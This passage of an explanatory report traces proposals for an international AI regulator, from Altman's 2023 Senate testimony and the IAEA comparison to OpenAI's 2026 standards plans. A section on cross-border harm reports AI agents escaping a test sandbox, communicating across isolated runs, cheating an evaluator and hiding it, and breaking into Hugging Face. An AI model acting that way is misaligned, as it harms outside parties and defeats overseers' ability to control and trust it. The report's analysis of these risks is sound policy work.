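# Proposals for an International AI Regulator: Altman's Senate Testimony, the IAEA Model, and the Questions of Mandate, Funding and Operation

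## What Altman proposed to the US Senate in May 2023

An international AI regulator is a proposed organisation through which states would set safety rules for the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems and check that developers follow them. No such organisation exists. The idea gained wide public attention on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate. Altman asked Congress to consider licensing powerful AI models. He also cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons, as a precedent for global oversight.

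Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, and convened the hearing with Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), lists thirteen senators present, four of them from outside the subcommittee. Blumenthal began by playing a speech that ChatGPT had written, in a voice that software had cloned from his floor speeches. Two other witnesses testified with Altman: Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a long-standing critic of current AI methods, and Christina Montgomery, the chief privacy and trust officer of IBM. The session ran for nearly three hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls for increased AI regulation in Senate hearing* (2023).

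OpenAI had released ChatGPT six months earlier, and CNN (2023) described Altman, perhaps more than any other figure, as the face of the new AI products. The hearing was his first appearance before Congress (WorkLife, 2023). Several senators thought Congress had waited too long to regulate social media and did not want to repeat the mistake. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, could not recall large companies ever coming to "plead with us to regulate them", according to a rush transcript (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*).

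### Regulators, treaties and licences

Altman made two proposals that press reports often merged. The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress*, for example, reported that he proposed "a U.S. or global agency" to license the most powerful systems. A US agency and a global one would have different sources of authority.

A national regulator is an agency that makes or applies rules within one state. Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, gave the example of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which must grant a licence before anyone can build a nuclear power plant in the United States. Such an agency's power comes from domestic law and largely stops at the border. A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it. It need not create an organisation, since the parties can carry out their promises themselves. An international body is an organisation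 that states set up by agreement, usually through a treaty, with its own rules, staff and budget. These bodies mostly deal with governments and seldom have direct authority over private companies, so an international AI regulator would probably have to work through national regulators or get unusual powers from its members.

Under a licensing system, a developer needs the authority's permission before training or releasing a model, and the authority can refuse or withdraw that permission. Registration only requires developers to report a model or training run to the authority, so the government knows who is building what but cannot stop them on the basis of registration alone.

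Both of Altman's proposals concern frontier models, meaning the most capable models at a given time and those close to them. Altman told Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, that only a small number of companies would be able to build such models because of the resources required. He saw some benefit in this, since governments would have fewer developers to watch closely, but he also wanted enough developers to give consumers a choice.

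### The licensing agency

Altman gave his most complete description of the agency to John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican. Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume, among other things, that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use the technology to kill everyone, and then to name two or three reforms in plain English. Altman's answer had three parts:

1. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". It could take the licence away, and it would ensure compliance with safety standards.
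2. The safety standards would centre on dangerous capability evaluations, which are tests of whether a model can do particular harmful things. Altman's example was a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's systems. A model would have to pass specific tests before release.
3. Independent experts, from neither the company nor the agency, would audit whether the model met the stated thresholds.

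The parts of Altman's proposal depend on each other. Without standards, the agency would have no clear ground for refusing a licence, and without outside audits it would have to rely heavily on the developer's account of its own model. When Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules, Altman replied that he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people.

Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, pressed Altman on which models the law would cover. Altman thought the easiest test would be compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model. Lawmakers could require a licence above a set threshold, though they would have to lower it as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, which he considered more accurate but harder to define. Asked for examples, he suggested a model that can manipulate a person's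 behaviour or beliefs, and a model that could help to create new biological agents. Less capable models, including many from open-source projects and start-ups, would face lighter rules.

These examples do not fit easily with another of Altman's answers. When Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, doubted that anyone could design a licensing scheme for such a vast technology, Altman said he did not want licensing for what models could do at the time. He wanted it as AI approached artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. But Hendrix recorded that Altman had told Hawley earlier in the hearing that the ability of existing models to manipulate and persuade was among his greatest concerns. A threshold of "can persuade" might therefore have covered models already on the market. To cover only future systems, a regulator would need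 to measure degrees of persuasion and choose a cutoff, and Altman did not suggest one.

It is also unclear when the licence would apply. In his opening statement, Altman referred to the "development and release" of models, and in a later exchange with Hawley he spoke of standards that a model should meet before training. In his answer to Kennedy, he described tests before deployment. The difference matters to a regulator because there is no finished model to test before training, so the agency would have to judge the developer's plans and precautions instead.

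The written version of the proposal is more cautious. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, made three requests near the end of a long account of OpenAI's products and safety work. He asked the US government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a crucial threshold of capabilities, along with incentives for companies to comply. He also asked it to consider bringing together a broad range of experts and organisations to write the safety standards and update them regularly. Finally, he asked policymakers to consider how to implement licensing globally, "including examining potential intergovernmental oversight mechanisms and standard-setting".

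The "or" in the first request meant that Congress could have met it with a register and no power to refuse anyone. Altman went further at the hearing. When Graham asked whether an agency should be able to issue a licence and take it away, so that a company could be put out of business, Altman agreed that it clearly should.

### The IAEA and American leadership

The IAEA came up in an exchange about jurisdiction. Durbin pointed out that even an excellent US agency could regulate only US companies and activity, not systems from abroad. He asked Marcus how an international authority could get the power to regulate everyone fairly. Marcus said the question was probably above his pay grade, and Altman asked to add something.

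Altman said that the United States should lead and act first, but that "to be effective, we do need something global". He conceded that the idea sounded naive and very hard, but said there was precedent: "We've done it before with the IAEA." He added that people had discussed similar arrangements for other technologies. He did not describe the IAEA's inspections or say which of its powers an AI body should have.

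Altman said the plan was workable because of the chip supply chain, the limited number of competitive GPUs (the processors on which developers train large models), and "the power the U.S. has over these companies", reasons that had little to do with the IAEA. He concluded that the United States could set international standards that other countries would need to join. This argument relies on American leverage over a scarce input. It could support a global body, but it could equally support American rules that other countries accept in order to get chips, without any international organisation.

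Graham said that a world organisation would never get things right unless it dealt with China. Altman answered that this was why "it doesn't necessarily have to be a world organization", and that there were many options, so long as some standard or set of controls had global effect. So on 16 May he was clear that rules had to reach beyond the United States, but undecided about whether an international body should make them. This reading fits the third request in his written statement, which asks policymakers only to examine potential mechanisms.

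Durbin had also raised a difficulty with nuclear comparisons just before Altman spoke. He said that government had been involved in nuclear technology "from day one", at least in the United States, whereas private companies were now building AI. Altman did not respond to this point. Nobody at the hearing examined how the IAEA works in practice or whether its methods could be applied to software.

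American leadership was a more constant theme of Altman's testimony than international oversight. He said in his opening statement that powerful AI had to reflect democratic values, and that US leadership was therefore critical. When Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, asked about the perils of a new agency, Altman first named the danger of slowing American industry so much that China or another country would move ahead. Welch said he would have more confidence in an American agency than in international discussions. Altman thought there was a way to do both. Licensing is in some tension with American leadership, since an agency slows the leading companies whenever it refuses or delays a licence. Rules that also bound foreign competitors would ease that tension, which is a practical argument for some form of international agreement, but Altman did not make it explicitly.

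### What Altman left open

Altman did not say what law would establish the US agency, whether it would be independent of the president or part of an existing department, how much it would cost, or who would pay. He mentioned auditors, but not government inspectors or a right to enter laboratories or data centres. The only penalty he discussed was loss of the licence, which would do little against a developer who had never applied for one. He gave even less detail about the international side of his proposal, specifying no founding treaty, list of members, voting rule, budget or procedure for a state that refused to take part.

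Senators questioned the witnesses in seven-minute rounds, which left little time for detail, and a company executive does not draft statutes. Altman could say more in his written answers to senators of 22 June. *Questions for the Record* (Altman, 2023) supported "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future generations of the most capable models. It compared this licensing to that in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, and suggested that licence holders might have to assess risks before release and adopt strong security. Altman also acknowledged "many open questions", including how to define the models in question and how to avoid burdening smaller firms. The answers do not set out a budget or an inspectorate, or describe an international body.

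Kennedy had asked in writing for a specific list of tests that a model must pass before release. Altman replied by describing OpenAI's own procedure, which the company was "constantly refining". Sometimes it set numerical targets, such as the share of requests in a risk category that a model should refuse, and sometimes it judged more broadly whether its understanding of the risks had settled enough to proceed. This may be a sensible way for a company to make decisions about a new technology, but a regulator would find it hard to use because a developer who loses a licence will want to know which test the model failed.

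### Marcus and Montgomery

Marcus wanted more oversight than Altman did, and sooner. His model was the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews new medicines before companies may sell them. A developer would have to make a "safety case", using evidence to argue that a system's benefits outweigh its harms, and qualified outside scientists would review it. An agency would then monitor the system in use and could recall it. He also asked for public funding of AI safety research, and thought the United States probably needed a Cabinet-level organisation to coordinate the work.

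Marcus's plan differs from Altman's mainly in what would trigger review. Marcus spoke of products that reach 100 million people, while Altman spoke of capabilities that future models might have. ChatGPT would plausibly have needed approval under Marcus's rule. Marcus was also worried about an existing product, Auto-GPT, which let a model write code and use the internet with little supervision. Outside programmers had built this open-source software after OpenAI released plug-ins for ChatGPT. A reviewer counting users might miss an experimental tool like this, so the number of users could hardly be the only test.

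Marcus was also more explicit than Altman about an international agency, which he had already suggested in an essay for *The Economist*. In his opening statement he said that the world might ultimately need something like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, but devoted to AI safety. CERN does research and has no regulatory role, so this differed from an international licensing authority, although the discussion moved between the two. He wanted the United States to lead and the whole world to take part. He argued that companies might support the plan because otherwise they could face different rules in each of some 190 countries and have to train a separate model for each, which would take a great deal of money and energy. This is a good argument for common standards, but a weaker one for having an international inspectorate enforce them.

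Montgomery opposed regulating the technology itself. IBM favoured "precision regulation", which sets rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the uses that pose the greatest risk to people. Companies would tell consumers when they were dealing with an AI system, and would assess high-risk systems for bias and other effects on the public. She considered the European Union's AI Act, then a draft, consistent with this approach. When Graham asked her whether the country should have an agency for the technology, she said, "I don't think so." Existing regulators could already act in their own fields, and she did not want a debate about a new institution to delay them.

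Hirono objected that systems are difficult to sort by use because one general-purpose model can write a joke or help with election fraud. As the hearing went on, Montgomery conceded that some AI tools might need a licence. When Booker asked whether she could imagine the need for a nimble agency to monitor AI, she answered "absolutely", though she then spoke mainly about giving government the skills and resources to regulate uses.

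### The senators' doubts

Few of the senators who spoke about a new agency opposed it outright. Graham called licensing the simplest approach, and Welch concluded that Congress could not keep up with technology and "absolutely" had to create an agency. The doubts were about whether the agency could do its job.

Durbin was not sure that Congress would respond quickly or with enough expertise. Christopher Coons, a Delaware Democrat, said that existing regulators were short of resources and lacked many of the legal powers they needed, and Montgomery agreed. Her concession weakens the case for relying on those regulators, but it does not strengthen the case for a new agency, which would need money and legal powers from the same Congress.

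Blumenthal, a former federal prosecutor and Connecticut's attorney general for 20 years, said Congress could create ten new agencies, but without money and scientific expertise the companies' models and scientists would "run circles around them". He added that for every success in government regulation one could think of five failures, and said this was true of the FDA and the IAEA. He gave no examples, so the remark is not evidence against the IAEA in particular. His point about expertise is stronger, because the agency would have to recruit from the same small pool of specialists as the companies it oversaw.

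Hawley worried about capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the industry it regulates. He said this usually happened to US agencies, and Marcus had earlier warned that burdensome rules might simply keep small competitors out. In the exchange that Hendrix transcribed, Hawley proposed letting people harmed by AI sue the developers. Marcus did not want to rule out lawsuits, but replied that they can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps. More fundamentally, courts generally compensate people after the damage, and the threat of a lawsuit deters only those who expect to be around to pay. Lawsuits are therefore a poor substitute for testing before release when the risks are as extreme as those Kennedy had asked about.

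Congress did not create the agency. As of June 2025, it had not passed a law giving the federal government broad authority to regulate AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). By then Altman had returned to the Senate and said that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous", as Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) reported.

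## How OpenAI's proposal changed between 2023 and 2026

On 22 May 2023, six days after the hearing, OpenAI published a much fuller account of the international body that Altman had mentioned to Durbin. The company has returned to the idea many times since, and its proposals have differed on who should lead such a body and how much power it should have over developers.

### The authority of May 2023

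OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) is a short post by Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist. It discusses superintelligence, which they defined as future AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI" (artificial general intelligence). They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would outperform experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest companies of the day.

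OpenAI's 2023 post "Governance of superintelligence" said the world would likely eventually need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. An international authority would oversee every project above a threshold set by capability or by resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits and test for compliance with safety standards. It could also restrict a model's deployment and set the level of security it required.

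Altman had not described such powers for a global body at the hearing. The proposal did not explicitly let the authority forbid a release, but the power to restrict deployment comes close. It would also exempt models well below the threshold from "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits", which implies that models above it would need licences.

The post also suggested that leading developers could agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year, with the new organisation backing the agreement. Alternatively, major governments could set up a single project that existing efforts would join. The post did not explain how anyone would measure a year's growth in capability, but it said that tracking compute and energy use could make the authority workable. It suggested that companies would first adopt parts of the regime voluntarily, and individual countries would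 then implement it.

OpenAI's 2023 post "Governance of superintelligence" did not name a country to lead the effort or mention the United States or China. It proposed that the international authority focus on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, and let individual countries decide questions such as what an AI may say. This narrow mandate would have made it easier for governments with very different politics to join.

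### American leadership, 2024 and 2025

By July 2024 Altman was calling for a coalition led by the United States. Fortune (2024) reported his warning that authoritarian governments could use a lead in AI to stay in power and develop new cyberweapons. He wanted the coalition to protect its lead with better security, build far more data centres and power plants, and agree on export controls and foreign investment rules. He also wanted new models for setting global norms, citing as one example the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names.

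The authority OpenAI proposed in 2023 would have restrained every developer above the threshold, whereas the coalition's first task was to keep its members ahead. The coalition could still write safety rules, but that task gives it a reason not to slow its members down.

Altman moved further from licensing in May 2025, when he rejected pre-release approval before the Senate and emphasized the danger of slowing American companies. He was discussing US law, so he was not strictly revising the international proposal. But the two are hard to separate, because an international body that relied on national regulators could not stop a release in the United States unless an American regulator had the power to do so.

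### A body that could slow development

In February 2026 Altman brought back the nuclear comparison. According to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026*, he told the summit that the world may need "something like an IAEA" to coordinate AI internationally, and that it should be able to respond quickly to changing circumstances.

On 8 June, Altman and Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the body a more definite purpose in *Built for broad benefit*. They wrote that an international organisation should ultimately help coordinate the leading AI efforts and reduce catastrophic risk. One of its goals would be to let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety work and society's defences could keep up. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* noted that Anthropic, OpenAI's chief rival, had made a similar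 statement the week before.

Altman and Pachocki expected AI that does AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years. They thought AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff by March 2028. Building such an automated researcher was also the first of the company's three main goals, so OpenAI was asking for a way to slow AI development while working on the technology most likely to require a slowdown. Altman and Pachocki argued that alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, is hard research, and that people will need AI's help to solve it in time. That argument has some force, but it depends on having a way to slow development before the automated researcher exists. They did not say who would decide that a slowdown was necessary, or what would happen to a company that carried on.

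Later that month, the heads of several AI companies joined the leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) at a summit in France. "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," Altman told them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Governments Must Lead on AI Governance*. The companies' own plan, however, called on governments to share certain oversight responsibilities with them through a common framework for setting standards, according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). The Brookings commentary urged the G7 to accept the offer, provided that governments and civil society helped write the standards and that the standards were enforceable.

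Altman set out his version in the *Financial Times* on 1 July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quoted his proposal for a "US-led international forum" of government representatives, independent technical experts and others. The forum would set standards, provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and give access to the technology to countries and companies that took part and followed the rules. Altman wrote that it could "serve as a governance mechanism over the labs" and guard against commercial pressure to race unsafely. He cited the IAEA again, this time alongside aviation safety rules and international financial standards.

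The plan's incentive is access to the best models. A country with no frontier developer of its own might accept a good deal of oversight to get it. But the threat of losing access is weak against a state that can build comparable systems, and weaker still against the labs that already have them, including OpenAI. Altman wanted the forum to govern the labs, yet the one sanction he described would mostly affect their customers.

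Pressure for a slowdown grew during July. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted Washington's help in building a plan, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the petition urged the US government to back an international framework that could throttle AI development, and that Altman had discussed the "need" to slow down.

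In August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*, the company paused reinforcement learning, in which feedback shapes how a model behaves, for two weeks on the newest models due for release. It also put its largest planned run of that training on hold, while smaller runs and other research continued. This is some evidence that OpenAI will accept delay when it chooses the terms, but it is little guide to whether the company would obey an outside body.

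### Standards that "would not be licenses"

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI took a firmer position on national law. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called on Congress in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) to pass mandatory safety requirements for the handful of laboratories building the most capable models. He also promised to seek compatible international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop". Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) described the change as a reversal.

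Twelve days later the company published its most detailed international plan, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. Under the plan, the United States would lead other countries in developing technical standards for frontier models, with particular attention to recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests frontier models, would run the process with national industry bodies. The process would build on a network of AI safety institutes in ten other countries, including Britain, France, India, Japan and Kenya but not China.

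The standards could cover three areas:

- **Self-improvement:** how to measure progress towards RSI, and how much research inside a company happens without people.
- **Human oversight:** for example, which automated research processes should trigger immediate review by a person.
- **Incidents:** how to classify, track and report them, using common levels of severity.

This is more practical than anything in the earlier proposals. A regulator could not easily slow automated research without knowing how much of it a company was doing, and shared severity levels would help governments recognise a serious incident abroad. OpenAI could cite a case of its own from that summer, when its AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test.

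OpenAI wrote in the plan that the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements for AI models". Each government would decide whether and how to write them into its own law. An international standard would therefore stop a model only where a state had made it binding and given an agency the power to enforce it.

Altman briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Altman considered no level of catastrophic risk acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%. He said the two main dangers were that people could lose control of the future to AI and that AI could concentrate power in too few hands. He argued that companies should not train a model unless they could make a strong case that it would stay under human control.

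Taken literally, that test is stricter than the licence he had described to senators in 2023, because it applies before training and tolerates no catastrophic risk. Someone would have to judge whether a developer had passed it, but Altman's requests to the Council were more modest. He asked for common standards that would let countries compare evidence and verify compliance, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing them. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) quoted him as saying that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". He said OpenAI had slowed down unilaterally before and would do so again. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had released new models in the preceding week.

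In the latest version, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), Altman and Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

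They suggested perplexity as a common measure. It scores how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of ten means, roughly, that the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice between ten equally likely words. This partly fills a gap in the 2023 post, which floated a cap on capability growth without specifying how to measure it. However, the 2023 post proposed a new organisation to back the cap, whereas Constantin found that the November post did not specify who would check compliance, what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules, or where the first limit should be.

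### The versions side by side

| Date and occasion | Who would lead | What the body could do | Could it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023, post on superintelligence | No country named | Inspect, require audits, test compliance, restrict deployment, set security levels | Probably, above a threshold |
| July 2024, call for a coalition | United States | Protect the coalition's lead, agree export controls, develop norms | No such power described |
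| May 2025, US Senate | Testimony on US policy | No international body at issue | Altman opposed approval before release |
| June 2026, post with Pachocki | No country named | Coordinate leading developers and make a slowdown possible | It could help to slow the field; no power over a single model described |
| July 2026, *Financial Times* | United States | Set standards, analyse risks, share technology with those who follow the rules | It could withhold access; no power to block a release described |
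| 21 September 2026, standards proposal | United States, through CAISI | Develop technical standards and common incident reporting | No, unless a state wrote the standards into binding law |
| 23 September 2026, Security Council | Governments, with no single leader reported | Support common tests, verification and incident reporting | No such power reported |
| November 2026, post on limits | No enforcing body named | Laboratories would share capability limits and show safeguards at each threshold | The limits could hold a model back, but nobody is named to enforce them |

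### Retreat or adaptation

The table gives some support to the view that OpenAI retreated from binding rules. In 2023 its leaders wanted an authority that could restrict deployment, but in September 2026 the company ruled out licences and approval requirements. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law dated 2 June, would make CAISI's evaluation of the most capable models mandatory, but it says CAISI's role is "not to approve or block deployments" (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*). Respect for other countries' sovereignty therefore cannot fully explain the September wording, because three months earlier OpenAI had not wanted its own government to have a veto either.

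The comparison with 2023 is inexact because the authority proposed then was meant for superintelligence, and OpenAI said that ordinary regulation would be enough for the systems of the time. OpenAI could argue that superintelligence has still not arrived and that it has dropped nothing. This defence is only partly convincing, because the September standards also deal with recursive self-improvement, a likely route to superintelligence, and the company ruled out approval requirements there too.

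A law can bind a developer without letting anyone block a release. It can require the developer to undergo tests, report incidents and admit independent assessors. OpenAI moved towards regulation of this kind in 2026, although it gave up the idea that a developer should need permission. Lehane asked for mandatory federal rules and endorsed four California bills, and he acknowledged that the company had previously declined to endorse some of the bills it now supported.

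OpenAI may instead have adapted its proposal to what governments would accept. Its September plan suited the politics of that week. President Trump told the UN on 22 September that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI, and OpenAI's plan put an American office in charge and left every government free to ignore the results. Curi (2026) reported in *OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks* that the plan came just after American and Chinese officials had discussed notifying each other of serious AI incidents, a subject on which OpenAI offered detailed suggestions. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* that the company had also agreed in June to comply with Trump's voluntary order on such reviews. This circumstantial evidence shows that the proposals fitted the government's position, but not that OpenAI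 would have asked for more under a different president.

There is also evidence that OpenAI had room to ask for more. Eight days after OpenAI published its June blueprint, Anthropic proposed a testing regime in which the US government could block or reverse the deployment of models that failed, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on the blueprint. Anthropic faced the same president and Congress. The government was also willing to interfere with releases. A Commerce Department order restricting foreign access had briefly forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, SiliconANGLE reported, and OpenAI had agreed to offer its GPT-5.6 models first to partners approved by the government. Political adaptation is a good explanation of why OpenAI left authority with national governments, but a poor explanation of why it opposed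 a veto by the US government.

The government's position is hard to treat as a fixed limit on companies, because they may help shape it. Curi expected industry recommendations to heavily inform the American approach to China. If so, OpenAI was helping to determine what Washington would accept, and by asking for less it may have made a stronger body less likely. Other companies have also left the hard questions unanswered. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared recent statements by five leading developers and found a variety of proposals without clear rules.

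Lehane gave a different reason for the company's new support for some state bills, the recent jump in its models' capabilities. This explanation fits the timing of the 2026 proposals better than either reading does, since the calls for a slowdown grew louder as the models improved. But greater concern about capabilities would normally be a reason to want a stronger regulator, and OpenAI was asking for one with less power to block a release than it had proposed in 2023.

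## Why create a new body rather than use existing ones

OpenAI's leaders asked for a new authority in 2023. By September 2026 the company wanted an American office to develop standards with the safety institutes that other countries already had. The case for creating a new organisation rests on four premises:

1. AI can cause serious harm across borders.
2. States that regulate alone fear losing ground to states that do not.
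3. No existing body can inspect or restrict the development of frontier models.
4. One body would do this better than several.

Cross-border harm and the fear of falling behind are reasons for states to cooperate, but they could do so through a treaty or existing organisations. To justify a new body, its supporters must also show that existing organisations cannot do the job and that a single institution could.

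### Harm across borders

The most discussed example is the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and communicated across runs that were supposed to stay separate, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, all without a person directing the individual steps.

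*The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that the models broke out of an offline "sandbox", a closed testing environment, and used a previously unknown exploit to enter Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff were unaware of it for several days. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, the company confirmed on 21 July that its agents were responsible, five days after Hugging Face reported the intrusion.

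The Panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a misaligned goal, the ability to act on it, and an environment that did not stop it. He said in the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that all three conditions had now come together in a real system. The Panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was, but it found that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones. Because a local failure could spread across organisations and borders, it suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security".

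The breach is weak evidence of international harm. Both companies are based in the United States. *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agents reached four accounts and that researchers considered the attack noisy and stoppable. The agents also never copied themselves out of OpenAI's infrastructure. *On the Loose* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) points out that their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, continued to run on OpenAI's computers. One company could therefore switch them off, and one government had authority over that company. But the incident does show that agents can attack an outside target that no one chose, and nothing about the method limited them to American targets.

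Open models are a stronger argument for a new body. Perrigo reported a common view that they are three to six months behind the closed models that carried out the attack, and that users can sometimes remove their safeguards. Anyone can download such a model, and its publisher cannot recall the copies. A government could ban it at home and still face attacks from a copy running abroad.

Statistics on incidents are less helpful. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), by a mostly Chinese group of contributors, cites a rise in documented AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Some of that growth must come from wider use of AI and more press attention, and the total does not separate domestic incidents from international ones. It also notes that the EU's cybersecurity agency recorded 11,079 attacks of all kinds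 in a year. Only 322 of them, about 3%, affected more than one member state, though an attack on a single state may still have come from abroad.

### Where national rules might be enough

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected that the Panel had treated an ordinary corporate failure as a new kind of technical danger. In their view, the system did what OpenAI had built it to do, and harmful shortcuts were the logical result of giving the agents a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced rules. They argued that liability for corporate misconduct is already sufficient reason to act and does not depend on contested predictions of catastrophe.

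Some of the facts support them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, writes that OpenAI's report acknowledged the company had seen models escaping their sandbox in late May and let the evaluation run. The Panel's immediate lesson was also that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. An American regulator with the right to inspect test environments might have caught the problem without a treaty.

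Friederike Schüür, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, that countries should govern any aspect of AI that they can govern nationally. She took the same view of regional rules and effective self-regulation by industry. She wanted the UN to concentrate on problems that cross those boundaries, such as monitoring AI incidents. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's reason for doing this internationally was that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern.

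This is a good reply to the view that everything can be handled nationally, but it shows only that states need to share information. They could do that with an agreed reporting form and a common database, and justifying inspectors and licences would take a further argument.

Part of that argument is that liability law has limits. In a passage of its brief that Tucker and colleagues quoted, the Panel noted that lawsuits over advanced AI raise hard questions about causation, reasonable care, and losses too large for a single firm to cover. A victim abroad would also have to sue in the developer's country or persuade its courts to honour a foreign judgment.

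The larger problem is that national regulation does little to reassure other governments, which have to take the regulator's word that a developer is safe. According to 80,000 Hours, the responses to the breach were questions from Congress, an industry pledge, disclosures by two other laboratories, and a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders to "ban superintelligence". None of these gave foreign governments any right to carry out their own checks.

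### The fear of losing ground

A licence or a pause delays a developer. If rivals abroad do not face the same delay, the government that imposed it may fall behind economically or militarily, so it has a reason to settle for weaker rules. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, called this a "race to the bottom" and gave it as a reason to act globally. Altman expressed the same worry to the Senate in 2023.

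Company leaders share the concern. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on developers to "pace the frontier" until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. Stokel-Walker reported that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed the idea but did not help to work out the details. One would expect this response from companies that would slow down together but not alone, although endorsing a plan without details commits an executive to little.

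Yet states do regulate alone. The European Union has its AI Act, and China has rules for generative AI services and for labelling synthetic content. Few such rules deliberately slow the training of the most capable models, where a government would expect to lose most by going first. The premise is therefore much more convincing for a slowdown than for regulation in general.

The fear does not directly justify a global organisation either. The United States controls about three-quarters of the computing power of the leading AI supercomputers and China roughly 15%, according to figures from the Panel's first report cited by The Next Web (2026). An agreement between those two states could cover about 90% of the total without the other members of the UN, but each would want proof that the other was complying. A neutral inspectorate could provide that proof, which is a better argument for an international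 body than the number of countries AI affects.

Another argument for a new body is fairness. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none. An agreement between only the United States and China would subject most of the world to decisions it had no part in making. Wider membership would make the agreement more legitimate, though not necessarily more effective.

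The fear of losing ground also makes a strong body harder to create. A state may want the body to bind its rivals but not itself, especially if it is ahead. The World Internet Conference group blamed "zero-sum" thinking, and export controls in particular, for reducing the room for cooperation. The complaint is unsurprising given its source, but the point applies to any leading state.

### What existing bodies may do

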